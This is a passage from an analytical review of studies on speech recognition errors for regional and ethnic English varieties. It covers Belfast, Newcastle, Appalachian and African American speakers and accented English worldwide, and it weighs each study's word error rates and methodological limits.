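
Markl (2022), in *Language variation and algorithmic bias*, avoided the problem of home-made videos by using IViE, a research corpus that linguists had recorded around 2000 to study intonation. It has 102 speakers, all aged 16, with about 11 from each of nine cities. Markl used the first two paragraphs of a Cinderella story that everyone had read aloud, about a minute each, and corrected the reference transcript wherever a speaker had misread the text. Google's and Amazon's transcription services then processed the recordings with their default settings for British English.

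The city labels reflect heritage and bilingualism as well as region. The London speakers are of Caribbean descent, the Bradford speakers are bilingual in Punjabi and English, and the Cardiff speakers are bilingual in Welsh and English.

Markl uses a regression to estimate how much each city's error rate differs from a reference city's, holding gender and speech rate constant. The table shows the expected WER for a speaker at an average speaking rate, calculated by adding each city's difference to the estimate for the reference city (Cambridge for Amazon, London for Google).

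| City | Amazon (WER, %) | Google (WER, %) | Google minus Amazon (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 11.2 | 34.9 | 23.7 |
| Dublin | 12.4 | 33.3 | 20.9 |
| Leeds | 12.6 | 30.0 | 17.3 |
| Cardiff | 15.7 | 34.9 | 19.2 |
| London | 16.0 | 35.0 | 19.0 |
| Newcastle | 16.5 | 34.7 | 18.2 |
| Liverpool | 17.2 | 37.8 | 20.6 |
| Bradford | 20.1 | 35.5 | 15.4 |
| Belfast | 20.2 | 44.1 | 23.9 |

Markl found that Amazon's service had reliably higher error rates for speakers from Belfast, Bradford, Liverpool and Newcastle than for speakers from Cambridge. Google's service had reliably higher error rates than for London only for speakers from Belfast. The Belfast result is the most dependable in the study because it is the only one found on both services.

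The choice of company mattered more than the accent. Amazon's estimated word error rate (WER) for its worst city, Belfast, is about 10 points lower than Google's for its best, Leeds. Both services mostly substituted words, but Google left out far more of them in every city. For one recording of a Belfast girl, Amazon had a WER of 9% and Google 60%, and four-fifths of Google's errors were deletions. These deletions may explain the strange gender gap in Google's figures, where the estimate for Belfast girls is about 20 points higher than for Belfast boys. Amazon did slightly better with girls overall. Jimenez and Kern's summary swaps the two companies' names, so anyone taking these numbers from a later source should check which company is which.

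Markl concludes that the services work best for southern British accents and suggests that Northern Ireland and the north of England are under-represented in the training data. The results for Belfast and, on Amazon, for Liverpool and Newcastle fit this. Leeds is also in the north, but Amazon did almost as well there as in Cambridge, and Google did better. The estimates for Amazon differ by more than seven points between Leeds and neighbouring Bradford, and the Bradford speakers' Punjabi background is a likelier reason than region. The London results may not hold for the city's other accents, which the speakers in the study do not represent.

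Everyone read the same story, so differences in vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the gaps, and Markl looked for causes in pronunciation. Several Belfast speakers said "hair" with the vowel that a southern English speaker uses in "her", and the software wrote "her", as would be expected of a system trained on Received Pronunciation. Other errors were unrelated to accent. In the phrase "the ball would be held", Amazon replaced "would" with "will" in 47 of the 102 recordings and Google in 41, probably because their language models had been trained on more text in the present tense.

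The study has better recordings and a cleaner comparison than Tatman's, but it has only about 11 speakers per city, and one-minute readings by teenagers are very different from adult conversation. Markl ran a second test on recordings of native and second-language speakers, and both services made reliably more errors with the second-language group.

### Appalachia and the Southern Vowel Shift

The confusion of "hair" and "her" is a single example. In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) asked how much of the error in recognizing Appalachian English comes from shifted vowels. Appalachia is the mountain region of the eastern United States, and many Americans look down on its speech.

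The Southern Vowel Shift is a set of linked vowel changes in the accents of the American South. In most American accents the vowel in "ride" is a diphthong that glides from roughly "ah" towards "ee". Many Southerners drop the glide, so "ride" sounds like "rahd". *I would like a diet Sprite* (Hampton, 2025) describes this as a stereotypical feature of both Southern and Appalachian English. The vowel in "bait" also starts lower, closer to the one in other people's "bite", while the vowels in "bet" and "bit" lengthen and move up towards those in "bait" and "beet". Listeners from elsewhere usually adjust after a few sentences, but a recogniser trained on speakers without the shift may mistake a shifted vowel for its neighbour.

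Lai and colleagues recorded people from eastern Tennessee, in southern Appalachia, and a reference group from central Pennsylvania, which is in Appalachia but not in the South. Both groups read a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text for speech tests. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a program that linguists use to transcribe speech and measure vowels. They scored it on vowels instead of words, comparing each vowel in the text with the one DARLA returned.

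DARLA made more vowel errors with the Tennessee speakers than with the reference group. Both groups read the same texts, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The researchers sorted the Tennessee errors by the vowel that had replaced the correct one and attributed 50.2% to the Southern Vowel Shift. The true share may be somewhat lower. Vowels that are close together are easy to confuse in any accent, so some of these errors would probably occur without the shift.

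*The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, a related study of Southern and Midland speech in Appalachia, reports that DARLA's word error rate was 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for Midland speakers, a gap of about 12 points and a ratio of 1.26. DARLA uses an older statistical method and makes far more errors than current commercial systems, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a phone would recognize a Tennessean's speech today.

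Pronunciation seems to contribute to errors in the Pacific Northwest too. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports a test of four major commercial systems on speakers from the region, using eleven pronunciation features that vary between its ethnic groups. Two of the features most closely associated with errors for African American speakers were keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" distinct, which many other Americans have merged, and the pronunciation of "a" before "m" or "n", as in "ban".

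### Newcastle English, error by error

*Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* (Serditova, Tang and Steffens, 2025) uses interviews rather than readings of a set text, so it can show what happens when people use local words and grammar. The interviews come from DECTE, a corpus of 72 hours of spontaneous speech from 160 people in the Newcastle area, with human transcripts that keep dialect forms.

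They first compared four recognisers on a tenth of the recordings. Google and the commercial system Deepgram had WERs between 40% and 60%, and the researchers dropped them. The commercial service Rev AI, set to UK English, did better than a modified version of Whisper and had an average WER of 31.95% on the whole corpus. That is about twice the WER Markl's study estimated for Amazon's recogniser on Newcastle speech, but Markl used different software and recordings of a fairy tale read aloud, which is easier to transcribe than interviews.

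Serditova and colleagues chose Newcastle partly because they read Markl as showing that its accent is among the hardest British accents for speech recognisers. Markl's figures support this only weakly. Newcastle ranked fourth worst on Amazon's recogniser, and its estimate on Google's was slightly better than London's.

The researchers then checked the transcripts of 32 speakers by hand against the audio and classified 1,076 errors that they could link to a feature of the dialect. Serditova and Tang extended the work to 83 speakers and 3,005 errors.

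| Cause of the error | Errors | Share (%) | Example (spoken, then transcribed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel quality | 721 | 24.0 | "like", "lake" |
| "p", "t" or "k" partly or wholly replaced by a catch in the throat | 414 | 13.8 | "bottom", "bump" |
| Diphthong without its usual glide | 403 | 13.4 | "tone", "tune" |
| "-ing" pronounced "-in" | 171 | 5.7 | "drawing", "drawn" |
| Other pronunciation, such as a dropped "h" | 117 | 3.9 | |
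| Local words and place names | 590 | 19.6 | |
| Dialect form replaced by a standard one | 294 | 9.8 | "me life", "my life" |
| Grammar | 235 | 7.8 | "gan" ("go"), "gun" |
| Spelling and missing plural endings | 60 | 2.0 | "maths", "math" |

Vowels are again the largest cause of errors, and the first and third rows together make up 37% of the total. The vowel in "price" produced the most errors of any vowel, with "mind" transcribed as "mean" and "bikes" as "backs", depending on which local pronunciation the speaker used. The vowel in "face" has little or no glide in Newcastle, and the software wrote "see" for "say" 36 times.

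The ranking of causes is less stable than the table suggests. In the first sample of 32 speakers, the "t" sound was the largest single cause, at nearly 23% of pronunciation errors, and vowel quality caused 19.6%. With 83 speakers, "t" fell to 13.9% and vowel quality rose to 39.5%. Vowels as a group, including those that lose their glide, caused the largest share of errors in both samples, about 45% and 62%. The finding that vowels matter most is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one sound.

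Local words account for a fifth of the errors. The most frequent by far was "aye", meaning "yes". In the first sample, two men used it so often, and Rev AI missed it so consistently, that the researchers left it out of one comparison to avoid distorting the result. The software also had trouble with "Geordie", the name for the local dialect and its speakers, and with place names such as Sunderland and Gateshead. Some errors in the table are more serious than others. Writing "my life" for "me life" loses the speaker's dialect but keeps the meaning, while writing "New Orleans" for "me own" loses the meaning too.

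Serditova and colleagues checked transcriptions of two local pronouns, "yous" (the plural of "you") and "wor" ("our"), for all 160 speakers, and counted a transcription as correct if it gave the standard equivalent. Neither age nor gender made a reliable difference for "yous". For "wor", transcriptions were more accurate for speakers aged 21 to 40 than for those aged 16 to 20, and background noise made errors more likely.

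Serditova and Tang also measured the vowels in "face" and "goat" for 12 speakers with high, low and average numbers of errors on them, tracing how the sound changed during each of 1,857 examples. An older woman with only one such error had long, clear glides, much like those of a mainstream accent. The two speakers with the most errors had short glides or ones that moved towards the centre of the mouth, which is the traditional local pattern. These measurements are better evidence than labels that a listener assigns by ear, but they cover a few illustrative cases without a statistical test. Two women with similar backgrounds and similar glides also had different numbers of errors, one and five.

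The Newcastle work has three main limits. It has no comparison group, so it explains errors but does not measure a gap between Newcastle speakers and others. The researchers excluded errors that they could not connect to the dialect, so the percentages in the table do not show how much of the 31.95% WER the dialect caused. They also compared error counts per speaker without adjusting for how much each person said. Men had 57.4% of the errors, but they may simply have talked more. In the statistical model, neither gender nor age had a reliable overall effect. Men had more errors on local words, however, which fits the long-standing finding in sociolinguistics that men use more non-standard forms.

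Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, analysed a leading open-source recogniser's transcripts of 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. As in Belfast and Newcastle, most errors were substitutions of similar-sounding words, and most of these changed the meaning. Errors often affected verbs and names.

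WER can also overstate how much a model's transcription has worsened. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), researchers trained Whisper further on speech from parts of the United Kingdom and read through a sample of its errors. The adapted models had a higher WER than the original on general test recordings, but some of the extra errors were only differences in spacing, spelling or how times were written. The researchers concluded that the adapted models were not necessarily worse.

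## African American English

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with Black and white Americans through the speech recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which gave them the comparison group that the Newcastle researchers lacked. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Most later work on AAE starts from this result. The main dispute is about the recordings, which came from two separate projects.

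### Two collections of interviews

The recordings of Black speakers come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews that linguists recorded to study AAE. Koenecke and colleagues used three of its sites: Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, a city in western New York. The recordings of white speakers come from a similar project, Voices of California. These speakers live in Sacramento or in Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area.

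The researchers cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each clip was to come from a Black speaker, given its length and the speaker's age and gender, and paired clips from the two groups that had almost the same estimate. This left 2,141 clips per group, 19.8 hours in all, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. Before scoring, they also standardized spellings, changing "aks" to "ask" and "gonna" to "going to", so that these differences did not count as errors.

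All five recognisers made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with a word error rate (WER) of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. The racial gap was wider among men than among women. The average WER was 41% for Black men and 21% for white men, compared with 30% for Black women and 17% for white women.

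The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. The WER was above 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), Black users said that speech recognition errors made them feel "othered".

### Sound or wording

Koenecke and colleagues then asked which part of the software was responsible. Recognisers at the time typically combined a language model with an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, and AAE could cause errors in either.

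The researchers ruled out vocabulary as the cause of the difference in error rates between groups. They collected every word that each recogniser had produced for any speaker, and these lists covered 98 to 99% of the words that each group had spoken.

To compare word order, the researchers used perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a language model predicts at each point in a text. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. The companies do not publish their language models, so the researchers used three public ones, and the Black speakers' words were easier to predict with all three. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. One reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280). Specific AAE constructions were still harder to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67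 for "he's a pastor".

The more direct test used 206 pairs of identical five- to eight-word phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both happened to say. Apple's recogniser had a word error rate of 28% for the Black speakers and 12% for the white speakers. Microsoft's had rates of 13% and 7%. The averages across the five companies were about 19% and 10%.

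The error ratio is about 2 on these identical phrases and 1.8 on the full clips, so Koenecke and colleagues' description of the gap as equally large holds for the ratio. The absolute gap falls from 16 points on the full clips to 10 on the phrases, because short, common phrases are easier to recognize for all speakers. The test shows that word choice cannot explain the disparity, which leaves pronunciation, rhythm and recording quality as possible causes.

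### Dialect density and the Rochester speakers

The Black speakers differed a good deal among themselves, so the researchers measured how much AAE each one used. Their dialect density measure is

dialect density = number of AAE features / number of words

Grammatical and phonological features count equally. In one 13-word clip from Princeville, "it done changed name" contains two grammatical features, "done" for a completed action and a plural without "-s". Elsewhere in the clip the speaker dropped the last consonant of "at", began "that" with a "d"-like sound and left out the "r" of "Enterprise". That makes five features in 13 words, a density of 0.38. (Researchers grade Arabic speech from formal to dialectal for similar reasons.)

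A linguist coded 150 clips this way, 50 from each site. Two other linguists each recoded ten of them, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74.

| Site | Speakers | Median WER (%) | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville (Black speakers) | 21 | 38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC (Black speakers) | 39 | 31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester (Black speakers) | 13 | 20 | 0.047 |
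| Sacramento (white speakers) | 17 | 18 | |
| Humboldt County (white speakers) | 25 | 15 | |

The Rochester speakers had the lowest dialect density and error rates close to those of white Californians. Within the sample, clips with more AAE features had higher error rates, and men had a higher WER than women and a higher dialect density (0.13 against 0.096). These results suggest that the recognisers had trouble with the dialect rather than with Black speakers as such. The Rochester evidence comes from only 13 people, and Koenecke and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences between sites hold more generally.

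### The objection from recording quality

CORAAL's interviews come from several projects that used different recording equipment. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) argue in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* that earlier studies overlooked this. If the sites with the strongest dialect also have the worst recordings, either could cause a high error rate there. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance".

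One study tested Whisper large-v2 on seven parts of CORAAL. On whole interviews, including the interviewer's speech, the word error rate ranged from 13.67% for Rochester to 33.16% for Princeville, which was recorded on tape. The second-highest rate, 26.55%, was for New York's Lower East Side, where the interviewees had no microphone of their own. The third-highest, 22.12%, was for a set of old tapes from Washington. Newer digital recordings from the same city had a rate of 19.78%, so tape alone made little difference there.

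The difference was much greater when Whisper transcribed the interviewees' utterances one at a time. Princeville's WER was 56%, about double the 25 to 27% for two sites in Georgia. For comparison, Li and colleagues tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary with professional sound that features interviews with Princeville residents. The WER was 29.31%, close to the Georgia figures.

This suggests that poor sound accounts for up to half of the errors on the Princeville tapes. The comparison is inexact because a film-maker chooses which speakers and passages to keep, and probably prefers clear ones. Princeville's wording is also unusual. Li and colleagues trained small language models on each part of CORAAL, and most predicted Princeville's text worst, so the site differs from the others in both dialect and recording quality. Training Whisper further on CORAAL lowered its average WER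 on utterances from 34.35% to 27.15%, but raised its WER on the film to 82.07%. The model may have adapted more to peculiarities of the recordings or transcripts than to AAE.

Li and colleagues had no white speakers, so their results cannot show how much of the 16-point gap comes from recording quality. Recording quality seems to have had a limited effect on Koenecke's study. Koenecke and colleagues knew that the Princeville interviews were on cassette and thought this unlikely to affect their main results. That now looks too optimistic for Princeville, but only 21 of the 73 Black speakers came from there. The interviews from Washington and Rochester are digital recordings from 2016, and the Washington speakers still had a median WER about twice that of the Californians. The Washington speakers also had a higher dialect density and a higher error rate than the Rochester speakers, as the dialect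 explanation predicts.

The identical phrases rule out wording as the cause of the gap, but not differences in microphones or rooms, because the researchers took the phrases from the same interviews as the rest of the speech. The groups also came from opposite sides of the country, so some of the gap may be regional. A better test would compare speakers of both groups from one region, recorded in one project.

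### One region, one project

The Pacific Northwest study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, comes closer to this. All its speakers are long-term residents of Washington State, and one project recorded them with consistent equipment. Sixteen people, four from each of four ethnic groups, read words from a list in the sentence "write ___ today". The researchers ran about four hours of this speech through the 2022 versions of four commercial recognisers.

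The average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Chicano speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Black speakers had higher error rates than white speakers on the recognisers from Apple (24% against 14%), Google (26% against 16%) and Amazon (9% against 7%), but both groups had a rate of 21% on IBM's. The researchers describe the disparities as consistent across systems, but the IBM result does not fit that description.

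When region, wording and recording project are the same, the gap is therefore 5 points instead of 16. Some of that reduction must come from speakers reading a fixed sentence instead of talking freely. With only four speakers per group, one unusual voice could also account for much of the difference.

Two other studies had similar results. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, related error rates to the speech rhythm of African American and General American speakers in a reading task. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that recognition was less accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors. Further training on Black speech reduced the gap but did not remove it.

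The evidence for dialect bias against AAE speakers is strong, because a gap recurs across different companies, tasks and recordings. The size of the gap in 2020 is less certain, and the estimate of 16 points is probably somewhat too high.

### Three features that cause errors

Researchers have studied three features of AAE closely. The first is habitual "be", as in "she be working", which means that she usually works, not that she is working now. Ngueajio and Washington report that Martin and Tang tested Google's recogniser and an open system called DeepSpeech on this feature in 2020. Both systems made more errors on habitual "be" than on other uses of "be", although Google's did better than DeepSpeech. They also made errors on neighbouring words. For example, "be comin'" can be transcribed as "became", which changes the tense.

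Speakers of African American English may drop the copula, leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy" or "they walking". This happens only in the present tense and only where standard English allows a contraction such as "she's". They may also simplify a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". This consonant cluster reduction occurs in other varieties of English too, and is more common before another consonant than before a vowel.

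Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the last two features separately and together. They selected 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers and divided them into three sets. The first has 4,891 utterances with words that end in consonant clusters but no place for a copula. The second has 2,706 with a copula, spoken or dropped, but no such clusters. The third has 2,439 with both. Within each set, they compared utterances with the AAE form to utterances with the full form, using a regression that accounted for age, gender and differences between speakers.

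The study tested five open recognisers. Two use Kaldi, a toolkit for an older design with separate acoustic and language models, and differ mainly in the amount of training data. Two are versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from untranscribed audio much as HuBERT does. The fifth is the smallest English-only version of Whisper.

| System | Overall WER (%) | Added WER when the copula is missing (points) | Added WER when a cluster is reduced (points) |
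|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training data | 56.4 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5 | 11.7 | 0.5 |

A missing copula raised WER by about 10 to 14 points in every system. Reduced clusters had little effect on the utterance as a whole, and only the result for wav2vec 2.0 large is statistically reliable. When Mojarad and Tang counted every cluster separately, the largest effect was still only 3.2 points. Reduction did affect the word itself, since the odds that a system transcribed it exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times higher when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster.

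The effects of the two features were additive. The researchers had expected the features to reinforce each other, because an error on one word removes context that helps with the next, but they found no sign of this. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a combined effect up to four points larger or eight points smaller than the sum. Larger models and more training data lowered the overall error rate but not the amount that either feature added to it.

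Part of the copula effect may come from the scoring. CORAAL's transcripts leave out copulas that speakers omit, so if a speaker says "they almost alike" and the recogniser writes "they are almost alike", the added word counts as an error and gives a WER of 33%. The added word removes a dialect feature but does not change the meaning. The study did not examine what the recognisers wrote where a copula was missing, so the share of such errors is unknown.

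The small effect of reduced clusters is also uncertain, because a program decided which clusters were reduced. On a sample of 2,714 words, it agreed with one human coder 64% of the time and with another 41%, and the two humans agreed with each other only 60% of the time. If many clusters have the wrong label, the measured difference will be too small. Another error could make the difference too large: wav2vec 2.0 sometimes writes "tes" for "test", which matches the pronunciation but counts as a mistake.

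Frequency explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Koenecke and colleagues, who attributed errors to pronunciation rather than grammar. In their coded clips, which averaged 47 words, speakers used an average of 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones. A dropped copula greatly impairs recognition of the utterance that contains it, but most utterances don't contain one. The 2020 test on identical phrases also excluded grammatical differences by design. The contrast reveals a weakness in dialect density, which gives a dropped copula and a reduced consonant cluster the same weight.

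Speech recognisers may retain more information about a reduced consonant cluster than their transcripts suggest. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of the two recognisers' encoders, using 6,760 words from CORAAL. The classifiers could tell reduced clusters from full ones with high accuracy. Even when a speaker had dropped the final consonant, traces of it remained in the sound, and the encoder's representation of the "n" still carried information about whether the word ended in "nt" or "nd". These results do not show whether the rest of the system uses that information.

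### The gap in 2026

The recognisers in the 2020 study are now out of date. In April 2026, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine downloadable models for *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) to find out whether large language models make bias worse. Many new recognisers pass the encoded audio to a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, mostly in standard English, and such a model might "correct" other varieties.

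The comparison by ethnicity uses Meta's Fair-Speech dataset. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 593 paid volunteers in the United States recorded about 26,500 voice commands on their phones. The group includes 180 Black and 124 white speakers, far more than in the earlier studies. In this test, wav2vec 2.0 runs without a language model, Whisper's decoder learned its language patterns from transcripts, and the other five models use a language model trained on text.

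| Model | White speakers (WER, %) | Black speakers (WER, %) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | 9.8 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 3.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
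| Granite-Speech 2B | 10.0 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups on all nine models. Their lowest WER was 8.5%, from Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, yet this model had one of the largest error ratios in the table. Part of the reason is that, compared with wav2vec2-large, it cut errors by 89% for white speakers and 80% for Black speakers. The gap shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 5.7, but the ratio nearly doubled because white speakers had so few errors left.

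That does not explain why Whisper large-v3 has a smaller gap than Qwen3-ASR by either measure. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that larger Whisper models do narrow the gap. But Whisper's gap is small because its WER for white speakers is unusually high, at 9.4%, almost three times its WER for Asian speakers (3.3%).

The 2026 study's figure of 10.5% for white speakers may be wrong. Veliche and colleagues also ran Whisper small on Fair-Speech and reported 4.51% for white speakers, less than half that figure. Their 16.99% for Black speakers is fairly close to the 2026 study's 18.6%. For Whisper large-v2, they reported 3.96% for white speakers and 9.52% for Black speakers, a gap of 5.6 points and a ratio of 2.4.

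In the 2026 study, speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) but the lowest with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (2.8%). In Veliche's results, the same age group had the lowest rate with Whisper large-v2. One possible cause is a small batch of recordings, mostly from older white speakers, on which Whisper produced long stretches of text that nobody had said. When Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-Speech, they found speakers with an average WER above 100% and removed them as outliers. If so, Whisper's real gap is probably close to Qwen3-ASR's, and the newest models are about as fair as the previous generation.

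The effect of language models is also less clear than Ginjala and colleagues suggest. They conclude that these models do not amplify racial bias. Their evidence is the ratio of the error rate of the worst-served of seven groups to that of the best-served, which is lowest among the accurate systems for Granite-Speech 8B, at 2.28. For Black and white speakers alone, the ratios are 1.3 to 3.7 for the five systems with a pretrained language model and 1.1 to 1.8 for the three Whisper models, which would suggest the opposite. This difference disappears with Veliche's figures for Whisper. The systems also differ in their training data, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the language model.

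Training data probably matters more. A model that Veliche and colleagues trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video had a word error rate (WER) of 6.29% for white speakers and 14.21% for Black speakers. For a larger model, trained on more than two million hours of mostly untranscribed social media video, the rates were 4.03% and 4.9%. However, in a regression that accounted for differences between individual speakers, white speakers still had about half the error rate of Black speakers on the larger model. Both results could hold if a few white speakers with very high error rates raised their group's average.

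Herron and colleagues pointed out that gender and race overlap in the Fair-Speech dataset. To correct for this and for similar imbalances between the age groups, they compared only groups that were alike in every recorded trait but one. On average, the differences by age and gender then disappeared, but the differences by ethnicity remained. All three recognisers tested had higher error rates for Black speakers and lower ones for white speakers.

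Ginjala and colleagues also state that everyone in the dataset read the same sentences. According to its makers, however, participants made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song. Differences in wording may therefore contribute to the gap. But people probably use less AAE grammar when giving commands to a phone than in a long interview, so the gap could well be larger in conversation than in this dataset.

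### Accents in the same comparison

Ginjala and colleagues tested the same nine models on English accents, using about 16,400 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The speakers reported their own accents.

| Model | Indian | African | US | English (England) | Australian | Canadian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 25.2 | 23.3 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
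| Whisper small | 17.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Whisper medium | 13.2 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.8 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 10.4 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
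| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.9 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The numbers are word error rates (WER) in percent. Every model has its highest WER on African and Indian accents. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B has the smallest differences between accents here, and Whisper large-v3 has the largest, with a WER for Indian accents more than five times its WER for Canadian ones.

Whisper large-v3 also did worse on Indian accents than the much smaller Whisper small. Half of large-v3's errors on these accents were inserted words, 495 in 511 recordings. Some were phrases repeated over and over. In other cases the decoder made up content, as when it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". All five systems with a pretrained language model inserted far fewer words.

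Ginjala and colleagues attribute the differences between these five systems mainly to how much each one compresses the audio before it reaches the language model. Among three systems with about two billion parameters, more compression went with a larger accent gap. But this pattern did not hold for ethnicity, and the three systems come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

Accuracy gaps on clean recordings can also change when the sound gets worse. Moderate background noise raised Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER for Canadian accents fell slightly. When the researchers silenced 30% of each recording, error rates rose steeply for every ethnic group, so the ratios between the groups' error rates shrank on every model.

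## English accents worldwide, 2021 to 2025

To see whether accent gaps close as the technology improves, Metzger and colleagues ran 16 recognisers, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on the same accented recordings and compared the gap across releases. They did not expect it to shrink steadily. Developers test every new system on Mainstream US English and would notice if it got worse there, but few test other accents thoroughly, so a new system can do worse on them without anyone noticing.

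### Sixteen recognisers and four collections of recordings

The 16 systems include three versions of Whisper, four of OWSM (Carnegie Mellon University's open near-copy of Whisper), two of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and three systems from Meta. The other four are from Mozilla, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, one each.

The researchers began with 39 collections of accented English. They dropped those that lacked accent labels or a control group of native speakers, those they were still waiting for permission to use, and those with too many unintelligible recordings. Four remained, and the systems' developers had not used any of them for evaluation.

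| Collection | Speakers | Material | Datasets in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | 12 language backgrounds, at least 20 speakers each | One short passage that everyone reads | 1 |
| L2-Arctic | 24 students, four each with Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish or Vietnamese as first language | Sentences from old books; a picture story that 22 of them told in their own words | 2 |
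| OpenSLR83 | Volunteers from six parts of Britain and Ireland | Read sentences | 1 |
| ALLSTAR | 102 second-language speakers from 21 backgrounds, 26 native speakers | *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights, two lists of short sentences from a hearing test | 4 |

The gap in each dataset is between the worst-scoring accent and a control accent. The control is Mainstream US English in seven datasets and Standard Southern British English in OpenSLR83. Only OpenSLR83 compares native regional accents with one another, as the British and American studies did. The other datasets mostly compare native speakers of American English with people who learned English as a second language.

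### Gaps that mostly did not shrink

The smallest average gap across the 16 systems was 9 points, between Irish and Southern British speakers in OpenSLR83. The largest was 26 points, between Vietnamese and US speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

Metzger and colleagues tested whether the gap shrank over time by calculating the rank correlation between release order and gap size, where −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release. They found a statistically significant decline on only two datasets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and the read part of L2-Arctic (−0.60), and the gap did not close on either. The second Qwen-Audio model, which did best with L2-Arctic's Vietnamese speakers, still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83, the gap grew with each of the last few releases, and for the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, it was back at the average for the whole period.

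The lack of a significant decline on the other six datasets is weak evidence that the gap did not narrow. With only 16 systems, a rank correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The results rule out a rapid, regular narrowing of the gap, but the test could easily have missed a slow, uneven one.

### Mean degradation

Metzger and colleagues also measured how badly an accent fares when a later system does worse than an earlier one. They take every pair of systems and subtract the earlier system's WER from the later one's:

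d(earlier → later) = WER(later) − WER(earlier)

They keep only the positive differences, where the later system is worse, and average them. The result is the mean degradation.

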